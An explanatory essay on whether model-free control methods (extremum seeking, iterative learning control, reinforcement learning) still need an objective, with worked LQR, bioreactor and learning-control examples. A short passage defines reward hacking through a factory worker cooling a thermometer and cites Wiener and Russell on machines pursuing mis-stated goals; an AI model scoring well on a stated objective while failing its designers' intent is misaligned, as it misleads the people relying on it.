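# Do model-free control and model-free reinforcement learning still need an objective?

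## What are the plant model and the objective, and what does the claim say?

Control engineers make a physical system behave in a desired way by choosing its inputs, such as the heat that goes into a house or the throttle angle of a car. They call the system the plant. Traditionally, they derive the control rule from a plant model, which is a mathematical description of how the plant responds to inputs. Good plant models can be difficult or impossible to obtain, and several families of methods do without them. Extremum seeking varies an input slightly and moves it in the direction that improves some measured quantity. Iterative learning control repeats one task many times and corrects the input between attempts. Data-driven control computes a controller directly from recorded inputs and outputs. Model-free reinforcement learning tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn high scores.

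"Model-free" means that a method uses measured data directly, without anyone writing down or first estimating a plant model. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of reinforcement learning and control theory, Recht (2018) observes that in casual use the term nearly always means having no model of how the state changes, and that many other modelling assumptions remain. All of these methods still need an objective, which is the general term for any way of telling better behaviour from worse.

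### The parts of a control problem

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a control textbook, begins with a household furnace. A sensor measures the room temperature. The controller, inside the thermostat, compares the measurement with a reference, the temperature someone has set, and switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is slightly too warm. The house and the furnace together are the plant. This is a closed loop because the controller uses the measured output to choose the next input.

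The same chapter gives a numerical example of cruise control in which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade subtracts 5 mph. An open-loop controller sets the throttle angle to the reference speed divided by 10, without using the measured speed. A closed-loop controller sets the angle to ten times the difference between the reference and measured speeds. At 65 mph, the 1% grade slows the open-loop car by 5 mph and the closed-loop car by about 0.05 mph.

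Feedback compensates for errors in the plant model but corrects almost none of an error in the reference. If the designer was wrong about the plant and a degree of throttle really adds 9 mph, the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph on level ground, while the closed-loop car slows by less than 0.1 mph. But if the driver sets the reference to 75 mph where the limit is 65, the closed-loop car goes 74 mph.

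Adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts itself as it runs, shows most clearly how little a designer can know about the plant and still have a well-posed problem. In *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, Wang, Paul and colleagues (2005) define an adaptive system by its goals, information and set of candidate controllers. A plant model is one kind of information, and they assume none. Their plant is "completely unknown" in structure, order, parameters and disturbances, and it may be unstable or nonlinear. Their work belongs to unfalsified control, which judges candidate controllers by whether measured data contradict the goal. The designer must still supply a finite list of candidates, at least one of which can stabilise the plant, and a cost function that scores each candidate on the data so far.

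### What data can and cannot reveal

The difference between the two kinds of knowledge is easiest to see on a very small plant. Let one number, x(t), be the plant's deviation from where it ought to be at time t, and let the controller choose one number, u(t). The plant then moves by the rule

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t).

The constants a and b are the whole plant model. The objective is to minimize the sum of x² + ρu² over all time steps. A quantity to minimize, like this sum, is called a cost (a quantity to maximize is a reward). The weight ρ sets how much control effort counts relative to deviation. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) studies this plant with random noise added. Its example is a room, where x is the distance from the preferred temperature, u is the hot or cold air, and the cost balances comfort against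 energy use. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) generalizes this problem to many states and inputs.

Take a = b = 1. Doubling the starting deviation quadruples the best achievable cost, so that cost must have the form Px² for some number P. The best input minimises the charge for the present step plus the best cost from wherever the plant lands:

Px² = minimum over u of [x² + ρu² + P(x + u)²].

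Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(ρ + P). Substituting this into the equation gives P² = P + ρ, whose positive root is P = (1 + √(1 + 4ρ))/2. Since ρ + P equals P², the rule simplifies to u = −x/P, so the optimal gain is 1/P. Recht gives the matrix form, in which the equation for P becomes the Riccati equation. The table shows the plant starting at x = 1 under the optimal controller.

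| ρ | Optimal gain 1/P | Deviation left after one step | Sum of x² | Sum of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 38% | 1.17 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 90% | 5.52 | 0.05 |

All three controllers are optimal for the same plant, each for its own value of ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the deviation is almost gone after one step. With ρ = 100, it takes about 23 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial value, but the controller uses a twentieth of the control effort. If a designer means ρ = 100 but installs the controller for ρ = 0.01, the objective comes to about 99, while the minimum is 10.5.

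Suppose a and b are unknown. Two experiments recover them. If the plant starts at x = 1 and no input is applied, it stays at 1, so a = 1. If u = 1 is applied from the same state, the plant moves to 2, so b = 1. With noise, the experimenter needs more readings and a least-squares fit, which picks the a and b that best predict each next state from the last. No such experiment recovers ρ, because ρ does not affect how the plant moves. Any record of the plant's responses fits every value of ρ equally well, however long the record is. Schiffer and Janson assume the same division, in which the algorithm has to learn the dynamics but is given the cost weights from the start.

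A model-free method could choose a gain without using a and b, by running the plant with one gain after another and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Computing that total still requires ρ.

Data about the plant alone do not reveal ρ, but data about an expert who already controls the plant optimally can, because the expert's choices depend on ρ. "No data reveal ρ" is therefore too strong as a general statement. In the small example, a gain of K implies ρ = (1 − K)/K², so anyone who knows that a = b = 1 and sees the expert use a gain of 0.618 can conclude that ρ is 1. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, recover both the plant and the cost weights from an expert's trajectories. Their expert works towards a fixed end time, so the optimal gain can change along the way, and that change makes it possible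 to distinguish the plant from the controller. Under a constant gain, u is always the same multiple of x, so the effects of a and b can't be separated. The method requires the behaviour to be optimal for a quadratic cost, the gain to vary enough, and the weight on the final state to be a known multiple of the weight on earlier states. It recovers only relative weights, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number doesn't change what the expert does.

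### The forms an objective can take

A cost formula is only one way to express what is wanted. For the heated room there are at least five:

- A formula, such as x² + ρu². Anyone can evaluate it in advance, for behaviour that nobody has yet tried.
- A measured signal, such as the reading of a fuel meter. It arrives while the method runs, and nobody needs to know the formula behind it. "Evaluation signal" is the wider term for the value of an objective as the method receives it, with or without a formula.
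- A reference trajectory, the output over time that the plant is meant to reproduce: 55°F until six in the morning and 65°F after that. The Pearson chapter has a weightier case in the glide path that an instrument landing system transmits to an aircraft's autopilot.
- A reference model, which is the desired response of the whole closed loop, written as a dynamical system. The demand x(t+1) = 0.38 x(t) is one. On the plant above it forces a gain of 0.62, the same controller as ρ = 1, and ρ never comes up.
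- Human judgement, as when an occupant lives through two nights of heating and picks the better one.

A formula commits the designer to a ranking of every possible behaviour, while a reference trajectory specifies only the best one. With a reference trajectory, the designer must add a rule for how bad a small, long-lasting error is compared with a large, brief one before a method can trade the two off.

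All of these objectives can fail to capture what the designer wants. The Pearson chapter describes a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, while someone in the study freezes. It also retells the story of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch was about to explode. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective whose pursuit yields what the designer wants. Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated objective while failing at what it was meant to express, as the worker did.

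### Where the worry comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the problem to general scientific readers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games and wins on points even though the nation does not survive. He concluded that we had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was warning about machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once they are running, because they act too fast and irrevocably, but people often quote him without this condition. A wrong purpose does less harm where an operator can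 watch and step in.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, extends the point from single machines to whole disciplines. In what he calls the "standard model", people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He thinks control theorists, operations researchers, statisticians and economists all work within this model, since they respectively minimise costs, maximise rewards, minimise expected loss, and maximise utility or profit. He objects that outside the laboratory people can seldom state objectives completely and correctly, and he proposes an "assistance game" in which the machine starts out uncertain about what people want. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* adds that these fields have little to offer on how to find the right objective and assume that one is in place.

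Control engineers do have a practice for choosing the cost, even if they lack a theory. Recht points out that the engineer usually has to accept the dynamics as given but is free to choose the cost, and that designers revise the cost repeatedly until the controller meets its specifications. He calls this a major challenge and something of an art form. In a blog post, he writes that everything we might care about has to go explicitly into the cost, the constraints or the solver's heuristics. In the position paper *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) agrees that capturing human intent in an objective is notoriously difficult, but expects formal control theory, with its explicit constraints and uncertainties, to make the design of objectives more rigorous. This is still only a proposal. It would help a designer state ρ precisely, but it is less clear how it would help anyone find out what ρ should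 be.

### The claim, in two strengths

The claim is that designers who use model-free methods still need an objective, even though they don't need a plant model. In the strong version of the claim, they always need a fully specified cost function, while in the weak version they always need some source of evaluation, which can take any form.

Two cases already count against the strong version. In the standard setting for reinforcement learning, as Recht describes it, the method submits a control rule and receives a trajectory with a list of rewards. For his purposes, it makes no difference whether the reward function is known. The example above also used a reference model instead of a cost. A defender can answer that somebody must have built whatever issues the rewards, and that matching a reference model implies a cost on the mismatch. But the designer didn't have to write down a cost just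 because an analyst can reconstruct one afterwards, and writing it down was the part that seemed hard.

The weak version, by contrast, risks being true by definition. Russell considers the suggestion that a machine should choose its own goals, and replies that its criteria for choosing would themselves be higher-level objectives. The reply is fair, but anyone who repeats it often enough can find an objective in anything. The weak claim stays refutable if we count as a counterexample any controller that reliably produces the behaviour its designer wants although nothing ranks one behaviour above another, either beforehand or while it runs.

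Any given method may remove, reduce or relocate the specification problem. It removes the problem if the designer no longer has to supply or arrange for an objective in any form. It reduces the problem if the designer still has to, but can state less or state something easier to get right, such as which of two nights was better instead of a value for ρ. It relocates the problem if going model-free moves the designer's burden from the plant model to the objective.

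Still needing an objective is not enough for relocation, because in the small example the designer needed ρ whether or not a and b were known. Losing the model changes how the designer can choose ρ and detect dangerous gains. With a and b known, the designer can calculate the table above in a few minutes and pick a ρ before touching the plant. The same calculation shows that any gain above 2 makes the deviation grow at every step. Without the model, the designer has to run the real plant to get each row, and a dangerous gain has to be detected from the cost data while the plant is running.

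## What does extremum seeking need in place of a plant model?

Extremum seeking replaces the plant model with a live measurement of performance. Solar installations, for example, use it to keep panels at maximum power as the sunlight changes. Skogestad (2025), in *Optimization Using Feedback Control*, compares it with real-time optimization, which computes the best input from a detailed plant model and doesn't require measuring the cost. Extremum seeking uses no model but relies entirely on measurements of the cost.

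### The loop

Let θ be the input and J(θ) the cost at that input. Nobody knows the best input, θ*, so the controller holds a running estimate of it, θ̂. Four operations go on continuously:

1. Perturb the input. The controller adds a small sine wave, the dither, so that the plant receives θ = θ̂ + a sin ωt.
2. Measure the cost J.
3. Multiply the measurement by sin ωt. If θ̂ is too high, the cost goes up when the sine wave goes up, and the product is positive on average. If θ̂ is too low, the product is negative on average.
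4. Integrate the product with a minus sign, so that dθ̂/dt = −kJ sin ωt, where the gain k sets the speed.

Near its minimum, a smooth cost usually looks like a parabola, J = J* + (h/2)(θ − θ*)², where J* is the lowest cost and h is the curvature. Write e for the error θ̂ − θ*. Substituting the perturbed input gives

J = J* + (h/2)e² + hae sin ωt + (h/2)a² sin² ωt.

Now multiply by sin ωt and average over one period of the dither, during which θ̂ hardly moves. The first two terms become multiples of sin ωt and average to zero. The last becomes a multiple of sin³ ωt and also averages to zero. The third becomes hae sin² ωt, which averages to hae/2. What remains is

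dθ̂/dt ≈ −(kha/2)(θ̂ − θ*).

The slope of the parabola at θ̂ is h(θ̂ − θ*), so this is gradient descent, although the controller is not given the gradient. With h = 2, a = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor kha/2 equals 1 per second. The error therefore decays with a time constant of one second, to 37% of its initial value after one second and 5% after three.

The approximation holds only if ω is large. The terms that average to zero still make θ̂ oscillate within each period, and the constant J* alone produces a ripple of size kJ*/ω. If J* = 1, the ripple is 0.1 at 100 radians per second, as large as the dither itself, and 0.01 at 1,000. Engineers often put a high-pass filter before the multiplication to remove the constant part. Because the dither continues even after θ̂ reaches θ*, the average objective value stays above J* by ha²/4, which is 0.005 here.

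### What the designer supplies

Besides the tuning numbers a, ω and k, the designer has to supply a signal to measure, the direction it should move, and any constraints. The direction is a single plus or minus sign, but if the designer gets it wrong in the example above, the error doubles about every 0.7 seconds instead of shrinking.

The designer doesn't have to write down J as a function of θ. In the averaged law, J* does not appear and h affects only the speed. The strong version of the claim, that a model-free method always needs a fully specified cost function, therefore fails here. The weak version still holds, because if the sensor is disconnected and J reads as a constant, the right-hand side averages to zero and θ̂ stays at its current value, even if that value is poor.

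The measured cost doesn't even need the right scale. McNamee, Nili Ahmadabadi and Krstić (2025), in *Extremum Seeking (ES) is Practically Stable Whenever Model-Based ES is Stable*, show that if the measurement J first passes through a smooth function v, the averaged loop follows the gradient of v(J), with an error that vanishes as the dither goes to zero. If v is strictly increasing, v(J) has its minimum in the same place as J. Perturb-and-observe, a still simpler variant that Skogestad describes, takes a step, compares the new cost with the old one, and reverses direction if the cost has gone up. It needs only a judgment of better or worse, which could come from a person, as when engineers tune a device using its wearer's preferences.

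This reduces what the designer has to state, but by less when the designer cares about more than one quantity. Skogestad notes that J is typically an economic quantity in dollars per second. A meter can measure a solar panel's power directly, but somebody has to write a formula that calculates a factory's profit from several meter readings and a list of prices. That formula is easier to write than J(θ) because it starts from measured quantities and leaves out how the plant produces them. But somebody still has to choose its relative weights, which is the same kind of choice as choosing ρ in the heated room.

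The objective given to a model-free controller is sometimes derived from a plant model. In *A Model-Free Extremum Seeking Controller*, Zuyev and Grushkovska (2025) simulate a chemical reactor whose concentration and temperature should follow a given curve over time. Their controller uses no model of the reaction and receives only one number, the squared distance from the curve. But the curve itself is a solution of the reaction's model equations under periodic inputs, which had given a better yield than steady operation in earlier experiments.

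### What the plant still has to do

Tan, Moase and colleagues call extremum seeking truly model-free in *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010*, but their analysis makes several assumptions about the plant. For every constant input, the plant must settle to one steady state and return to it after a disturbance; otherwise there is no curve J(θ) to descend. Disturbances must also be uncorrelated with the dither, because multiplying by the dither doesn't separate a disturbance at the same frequency from a response to the input.

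The loop also needs three separate time scales. The plant must settle quickly compared with the dither, so that each measurement reflects the present input, and the dither must be quick compared with the movement of θ̂, so that the averaging works. A designer therefore has to know roughly how long the plant takes to settle, even if they know nothing else about it. Long delays require more knowledge. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, compensates for them with a predictor, notes that a predictor is always model-based, and uses the data to estimate the curvature that the predictor needs.

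Even when all this holds, the loop finds only a local optimum. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a performance curve that approximates engine calibration, where higher is better:

e^(−(x−3)²/0.5) + 1.5e^(−(x−5)²/1.5).

The example's performance curve has a peak of about 1.1 near x = 3 and a higher one of 1.5 at x = 5, with a valley between them at about x = 3.8. A search that starts below x = 3.8 climbs the lower peak and stays there, about a quarter short of the best performance. The method can also be slow. The plant has a time constant of 0.01 seconds, but with the first choice of gain, the averaged law has a time constant of about 1,000 seconds near the higher peak. Raising the gain a hundredfold and adding filters to suppress the resulting oscillations speeds up convergence.

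Suttner, Ebenbauer and Dashkovskiy (2026) propose a way to deal with local optima. Their dither moves the input around a sphere, and the averaged motion follows the gradient of the objective's average over the ball inside that sphere. A large enough ball can smooth out small dips in the objective. The controller then optimizes the smoothed objective instead of the original, so the choice of ball size also affects where it ends up.

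### History and proofs

The French engineer Maurice Leblanc described the idea of extremum seeking in 1922, as a way to send electric power to a tram without contact. Because the air gap between the tram and the line kept changing, he proposed a mechanism that would continually adjust an inductance on the tram to hold the power at its maximum. Tan and colleagues suspect that nobody built it. Soviet researchers worked on similar methods during the Second World War, and in 1951 Draper and Li used one to choose the ignition timing that gave an engine the most power. Many variants followed in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly without proofs. According to Oliveira, a 1958 paper argued that the approach would be impractically slow for plants with many adjustable parameters and several time lags, and that adaptive controllers would need increasingly accurate models. Control theorists did turn to model-based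 adaptation for several decades, though engineers kept using extremum seeking.

Krstic and Wang (2000), in *Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems*, gave the first proof that extremum seeking feedback is stable. Earlier theory had treated the plant as a fixed curve, at most with linear dynamics attached. Their proof covers general nonlinear plants, including unstable ones, as long as the curve from set point to output has a maximum and a controller can stabilize the plant near each of its equilibria. For an unstable plant, someone must supply that controller first. Oliveira summarizes the result as exponential convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum, which the designer can shrink by adjusting the perturbation. Krstic and Wang contrast their problem with mainstream adaptive control, which steers a plant to a known set point. With extremum seeking,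 the designer doesn't need to know the right set point but must still specify the quantity to maximize.

The 2000 result is local, so it covers only starting points near the optimum. McNamee and colleagues give a more general condition for costs that respond immediately to the input. They compare the loop with an idealized version that receives the true derivatives of J. If that version reaches the optimum from every starting point, the designer can choose any size for the region of starting points and any final distance from the optimum, and the model-free loop will achieve both once a is small enough and ω is large enough. The designer doesn't have to analyse each possible dither separately.

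Their example shows why this helps. For the cost θ₁⁴ + (θ₁ + θ₂)⁴, which is very flat around its minimum at zero, one particular pair of dithers makes the minimum unstable in the averaged system, however small the dithers are. The method still works despite this instability, because the averaged system settles into a small cycle around the minimum with a radius of about 0.24a, and a smaller dither brings it as close as needed. The theorem doesn't help with the engine curve above, because true gradient ascent also gets stuck on the lower peak. Without a formula for J, a designer usually can't check which kind of curve the plant has.

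### A bioreactor with two optima

Dewasme and Vande Wouwer (2025), in *Principles and Applications of Model-free Extremum Seeking*, simulate a tank of microalgae. Fresh medium containing nitrogen flows in, and the mixture of algae and medium flows out at the same rate. The input is the dilution rate D, the fraction of the tank's volume that the flow replaces per day. The output is productivity, DX, where X is the concentration of algae. Raising D increases the flow but lowers the concentration of algae in it.

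The controller doesn't use the equations of the reactor, but they let us check what it finds. Let Q be the amount of nitrogen per gram of algae, Q_min the least the algae can live on, and S_in the concentration of nitrogen in the fresh medium. With the effect of light absorbed into the maximal growth rate μmax, the algae grow at the rate μmax(1 − Q_min/Q). In steady state, growth must equal dilution, so Q = Q_min μmax/(μmax − D). If the algae take up nearly all the nitrogen, then X = S_in/Q, and productivity is

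DX = D S_in(μmax − D)/(μmax Q_min).

This is a parabola in D that is zero at D = 0 and at D = μmax, so its maximum is at D = μmax/2.

Now suppose the operator pays for the medium. Let c be the price of a litre, expressed in grams of algae. The medium costs cD per litre of tank per day, and the profit is DX − cD. Setting its derivative to zero gives a new optimum:

D = (μmax/2)(1 − cQ_min/S_in).

The ratio S_in/Q_min is the highest concentration the algae could reach. If a litre of medium costs half of what the algae in a litre at that concentration are worth, the best dilution rate drops from μmax/2 to μmax/4. The table gives the results in units of μmax S_in/Q_min.

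| Signal to maximize | Dilution rate reached | Productivity DX | Profit DX − cD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | μmax/2 | 0.250 | 0 |
| DX − cD | μmax/4 | 0.188 | 0.063 |

An operator who maximizes productivity gets a third more algae but makes no money, a smaller version of what happens to the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. The same loop finds either optimum, depending on which signal the operator connects to it. Like ρ, c can't be determined from data about the plant, and without a model the operator has to run the reactor to compare the two rows.

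On the real reactor that comparison takes time. In the simulation, the basic loop needs about 40 days to converge, because the dither has to be slow compared with the growth of algae and θ̂ has to change more slowly still. Adding a term proportional to the estimated gradient halves the time. As another remedy, Dewasme and Vande Wouwer fit a parabola and a first-order lag to the data while the reactor runs. That is a rough plant model, so this version is no longer strictly model-free. They also show that the loop can hold the reactor at a point on the curve with a chosen slope instead of at the top, and use this to aim for a productivity of 0.4 grams per litre per day. This target is yet another objective, for an operator who wants enough algae rather than as much as possible.

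### Constraints need their own measurements

If the dilution rate D rises above μmax, the flow carries the algae away faster than they can grow. Productivity falls to zero at every such rate, so the loop has no slope to follow back. Basic extremum seeking has no mechanism to keep D below μmax. Dewasme and Vande Wouwer know the limit from analyzing the plant model, which a model-free designer doesn't have.

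Safe extremum seeking adds a second signal, a safety margin b(θ) that is positive when the plant is safe and negative when it isn't. For the algae, b could be the measured concentration minus some minimum. Williams, Krstic and Scheinker (2024), in *Local Practical Safe Extremum Seeking with Assignable Rate of Attractivity*, assume that J and b can be measured but that their formulas are unknown. Their controller estimates both gradients with the same dither. It follows the gradient of J as long as the margin isn't shrinking faster than rb, where r is a rate the designer chooses, and otherwise corrects the direction. For example, if the temperature is 10 degrees from its limit and r = 0.1 per second, it may approach the limit at no more than one degree per second, and this maximum falls as the temperature gets closer.

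They prove that, for a quadratic cost, a linear margin and a start near the constrained optimum, the margin at time t is at least b(0)e^(−rt) plus an error term. The error term can be negative, so the plant may cross the limit slightly. The designer can make the violation as small as desired by using a smaller, faster dither and faster filters. *Semi-Global Practical Extremum Seeking with Practical Safety* (2023) presents an earlier version that covers a much larger set of starting points and some non-convex problems. According to Williams and colleagues, that version achieves this wider coverage by adapting slowly, and it doesn't let the designer choose r.

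In *Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control*, Wang, McNamee and Nili Ahmadabadi (2026) put the constraint into the objective instead. The loop minimizes J − w log b, which goes to infinity as the margin b goes to zero. They prove that the plant never crosses the limit if it starts away from it, a is small enough and ω is large enough. The added term also shifts the optimum. If J = θ², the limit is at θ = 1 and w = 0.1, the minimum moves from 0 to about −0.05. The designer has to choose w, and thus how much performance to give up for distance from the limit.

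How small a must be depends on how steeply J and b change near the limit, which a model-free designer doesn't know. Both proofs also assume that J and b respond immediately to the input, so they don't cover a plant that overshoots before it settles. Their guarantees cover only dangers that someone has thought to measure.

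## What must be fixed before iterative learning control begins?

Extremum seeking searches for one good setting and stays there, but many machines have to repeat a movement. A robot arm, for example, picks up a part, sets it down on a conveyor and goes back for the next one. Iterative learning control corrects the input between repetitions. Somebody has to fix the reference trajectory for the whole movement before the first repetition.

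*A Learning-Based Method for High-Performance Tracking Control* (Bristow, Tharayil and Alleyne, 2006) compares iterative learning control to a basketball player who practises free throws from one spot, watches each ball and adjusts the next throw. This method adjusts an input signal, which the machine then plays back open-loop, whereas adaptive control changes the controller. The basic idea of iterative learning control appeared in a US patent filed in 1967 and in a Japanese article of 1978, but interest became widespread only after a series of articles in 1984.

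The machine has to return to its starting position between attempts. A related method, repetitive control, suits machines that run without stopping. *A survey of methods for handling initial state shifts in iterative learning control* names the internal model principle as the theoretical basis of repetitive control.

### Learning from trial to trial

Engineers call each attempt a trial. On trial k, the controller applies the input uₖ(t), records the output yₖ(t) and calculates the error eₖ(t) = r(t) − yₖ(t), where r is the reference. Rogers, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Learning Control*, give the early update law as

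uₖ₊₁(t) = uₖ(t) + Γ ėₖ(t).

Here ė is the rate of change of the error, and Γ is a gain that the designer chooses. Let the plant be ẋ = Ax + Bu with output y = Cx, so that the output changes at the rate CAx + CBu. Adding Γėₖ to the input immediately raises that rate by CBΓėₖ. The error in the next trial then obeys

ėₖ₊₁ = (I − CBΓ)ėₖ − CA(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ).

The first term is what remains of the old error after the correction. The second arises because corrections earlier in the trial have moved the plant to a different state. Rogers and colleagues report that the error converges to zero over the trials if ‖I − CBΓ‖ < 1. The matrix A doesn't appear in this condition, so the error can converge even if the plant is unstable, as long as each trial is finite in length. If CB = 0, no choice of Γ satisfies the condition, and the designer needs a different law.

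With one input and one output, the condition is that CBΓ must lie between 0 and 2. Bristow and colleagues point out that, for the sampled version of the law, a designer can satisfy this condition knowing only the sign of CB and an upper limit on its size. This sign is a property of the plant, whereas the sign required in extremum seeking depended on whether the measured quantity should go up or down.

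The early analysis rested on five assumptions, which Rogers and colleagues list:

1. Someone has specified the reference trajectory.
2. The plant returns to the same initial state before every trial.
3. The plant's dynamics stay the same throughout the trials.
4. The controller uses the error from one trial to form the input for the next.
5. Exactly one input makes the plant produce the reference.

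Much of the later research relaxes these assumptions, for example by allowing imperfect resets or a reference that changes between trials. But someone or something must still supply the changing reference, which is the only item on the list that specifies the desired behavior.

The designer doesn't write down a cost function, so the strong version of the claim fails here too. But supplying a reference isn't always easier than writing a cost function, because a reference can consist of thousands of samples, each of which should be right for the task.

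### A plant with two states

Rogers and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated plant with two state variables:

x₁(t+1) = −0.8x₁(t) − 0.22x₂(t) + 0.5u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t).

The reference is sin(0.08t) over 100 time steps. Since the input affects the output one step later, the update law uses the error at the next step in place of the derivative: uₖ₊₁(t) = uₖ(t) + γeₖ(t+1). Raising u by 1 raises the next output by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so CB = 1 and the contraction factor is |1 − γ|. The gains tested are 0.5, 0.85, 1.15 and 1.5, which give factors of 0.5, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5. The output converges to the sine with all four gains, and the update law contains no model of the plant.

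The contraction factor describes exactly what happens to the error at the first time step. Errors at later steps are also affected by corrections made at earlier steps. The plant's equations show that one unit of input changes the output by 1 after one step, −0.37 after two and 0.08 after three. An error that stays nearly constant for many steps is therefore corrected by about 0.71γ times its size, while an error that changes sign at every step is corrected by 1.36γ times its size. The table shows how much of each error remains after one update, in the middle of a trial and early in the learning.

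| Gain γ | Contraction factor | Slow error left | Alternating error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 65% | 32% |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 40% | 15% |
| 1.15 | 0.15 | 19% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 6% | 104% |

The reference is slow, taking about 79 steps per cycle, so the gain of 1.5 initially reduces the error fastest, even though this gain has a worse contraction factor than the two middle gains. With the same gain, an alternating error would grow by 4% per trial at first.

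### Why errors can grow before they shrink

Errors eventually shrink because an input affects only later outputs. If γ = 0.5 and CB = 1, the error at the first time step halves in every trial. Once it is negligible, corrections at that step no longer disturb the second step, so the error there also halves in each trial. The same then happens at each later step. Until the errors at early steps become negligible, corrections there can cause large errors later in the trial.

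Bristow and colleagues give an example of a plant where this goes badly. One unit of input raises the output by 1 after one step, 1.8 after two and 2.43 after three, with a peak of about 3.9 after nine. If the error is 1 at the first step and zero everywhere else, a gain of 0.5 makes the next trial's error 0.5 at the first step, −0.9 at the second, −1.2 at the third and −1.9 at the ninth. The following trial corrects for all of these errors, and those corrections disturb later steps in turn. In their simulation, with 50 steps per trial and a smooth reference, the error grows by nine orders of magnitude over the first 12 trials before converging to zero, even though the contraction factor is 0.5 throughout.

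No real machine would survive this, so designers look for monotonic convergence, in which the error shrinks at every trial. The sign and size of CB alone do not guarantee it, because the side effects depend on the rest of the plant's dynamics. One remedy is a low-pass filter that removes rapid variations from the learned input. Bristow and colleagues show that the error can then no longer go to zero for every reference, so the designer must decide how much accuracy to give up for smoother learning. They also recommend starting with low gains and watching the signals for several trials after the error seems to have settled.

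### Plant knowledge for one task

Rogers and colleagues also describe what a broad class of linear learning laws converges to. Let T be the operator that turns a whole input signal into the output signal it produces. An inverse of the plant would turn any desired output into the input that produces it. The learned input is u* = N*r, where N* is the operator N that minimises

‖(I − TN)r‖.

Only the effect on r counts in this expression, so N* is the best possible inverse of the plant in the direction of the reference but may be wrong in every other direction. In the example above, an engineer can double the learned input to produce a sine of twice the height, because the plant is linear and starts from zero. The learning has to start again for a faster sine or a sudden step. The engineer could calculate the plant's full response from the same recordings, but that would be a plant model, and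 the update law doesn't use one.

More trials improve this knowledge of the plant but give no evidence about whether the reference was right. The cruise controller held 74 mph when its driver mistakenly asked for 75. Learning over repeated drives along the same road would bring the car to exactly 75, the mistaken speed.

### When no input can produce the reference

Meng and Zhang (2022), in *Fundamental Trackability Problems for Iterative Learning Control*, examine the assumption that exactly one input produces the reference. They call a trajectory trackable if at least one input produces it and realizable if exactly one does. For linear plants in continuous time, they prove that perfect tracking is possible if and only if the trajectory is trackable. For example, if a room starts every trial at 55°F, a curve that starts at 65°F is not trackable because no input can make the room follow it.

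When several inputs produce the same output, the reference does not determine which one to use. A room with two heaters can follow one temperature curve with either heater supplying most of the heat. Meng and Zhang show that the final input then depends heavily on the input used in the first trial. A designer who prefers one heater has to specify that separately.

If no input produces the reference, the designer has to decide which errors matter most. For example, suppose the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) starts at 0 and its input is limited to between −1 and 1, so its output can't change by more than 1 per step. The reference for the next three steps is 0, 3, 0. If the three squared errors count equally, the best achievable output is 0.67, 1.67, 0.67. If the middle one counts double, the best output is 1, 2, 1. For the reference 0, 1, 0, which the plant can follow, the best output is the same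 for any positive weights. A reference can replace a cost function only if the plant can follow it, and a designer without a plant model can't calculate in advance whether the plant can.

Norm-optimal learning makes these weights explicit. After trial k, it chooses the next input u to minimise ‖e‖² + ‖u − uₖ‖², with one set of weights on the error and another on the change in the input. The basic version uses a plant model to predict the error. If exactly one input produces the reference, the weights affect only how quickly the learning reaches it. If input limits put the reference out of reach, Rogers and colleagues show that the learning converges to an input with the smallest weighted error, so the error weights help determine the final input.

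Software can tune some of the weights. In *Differentiable Iterative Learning Control for Black-Box Position-Commanded Manipulators*, Al-Ghaili, Qasim and Almubarak (2026) use a six-joint robot arm whose internal controller they can't access. Their method adjusts the penalties on large and uneven corrections between trials. After two updates, the average joint error was 78.8% lower than with fixed penalties. But the tuning needed its own objective, which scores predicted accuracy and smoothness. They also kept the desired trajectory and the weights on the joint errors fixed, and before the learning began they identified a model of how changes in the command affect the motion.

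### Updating the reference as well

Zhuang, González and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End ILC for Repetitive Untrackable Tasks*, let the learning change the reference. They simulate a desktop printer whose printhead should move as fast as possible, ideally in a sudden jump that no realistic input can produce. A feedback controller follows an adjustable reference r instead of the desired trajectory y_d. After each trial, the method chooses a new r and a new input u to minimise

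Q‖r − y‖² + R‖u − uₖ‖² + S‖u‖² + W‖y_d − r‖² + W_r‖r‖².

The five terms penalise the error in following the adjustable reference, changes in the input, the size of the input, the distance between the adjustable reference and the desired trajectory, and the size of the adjustable reference. The objective therefore still includes the desired trajectory, even though the plant can't follow it. The designer also has to choose five weights. In the simulation, Q, W and W_r are 1,000, R is 0.01 and S is 0.001.

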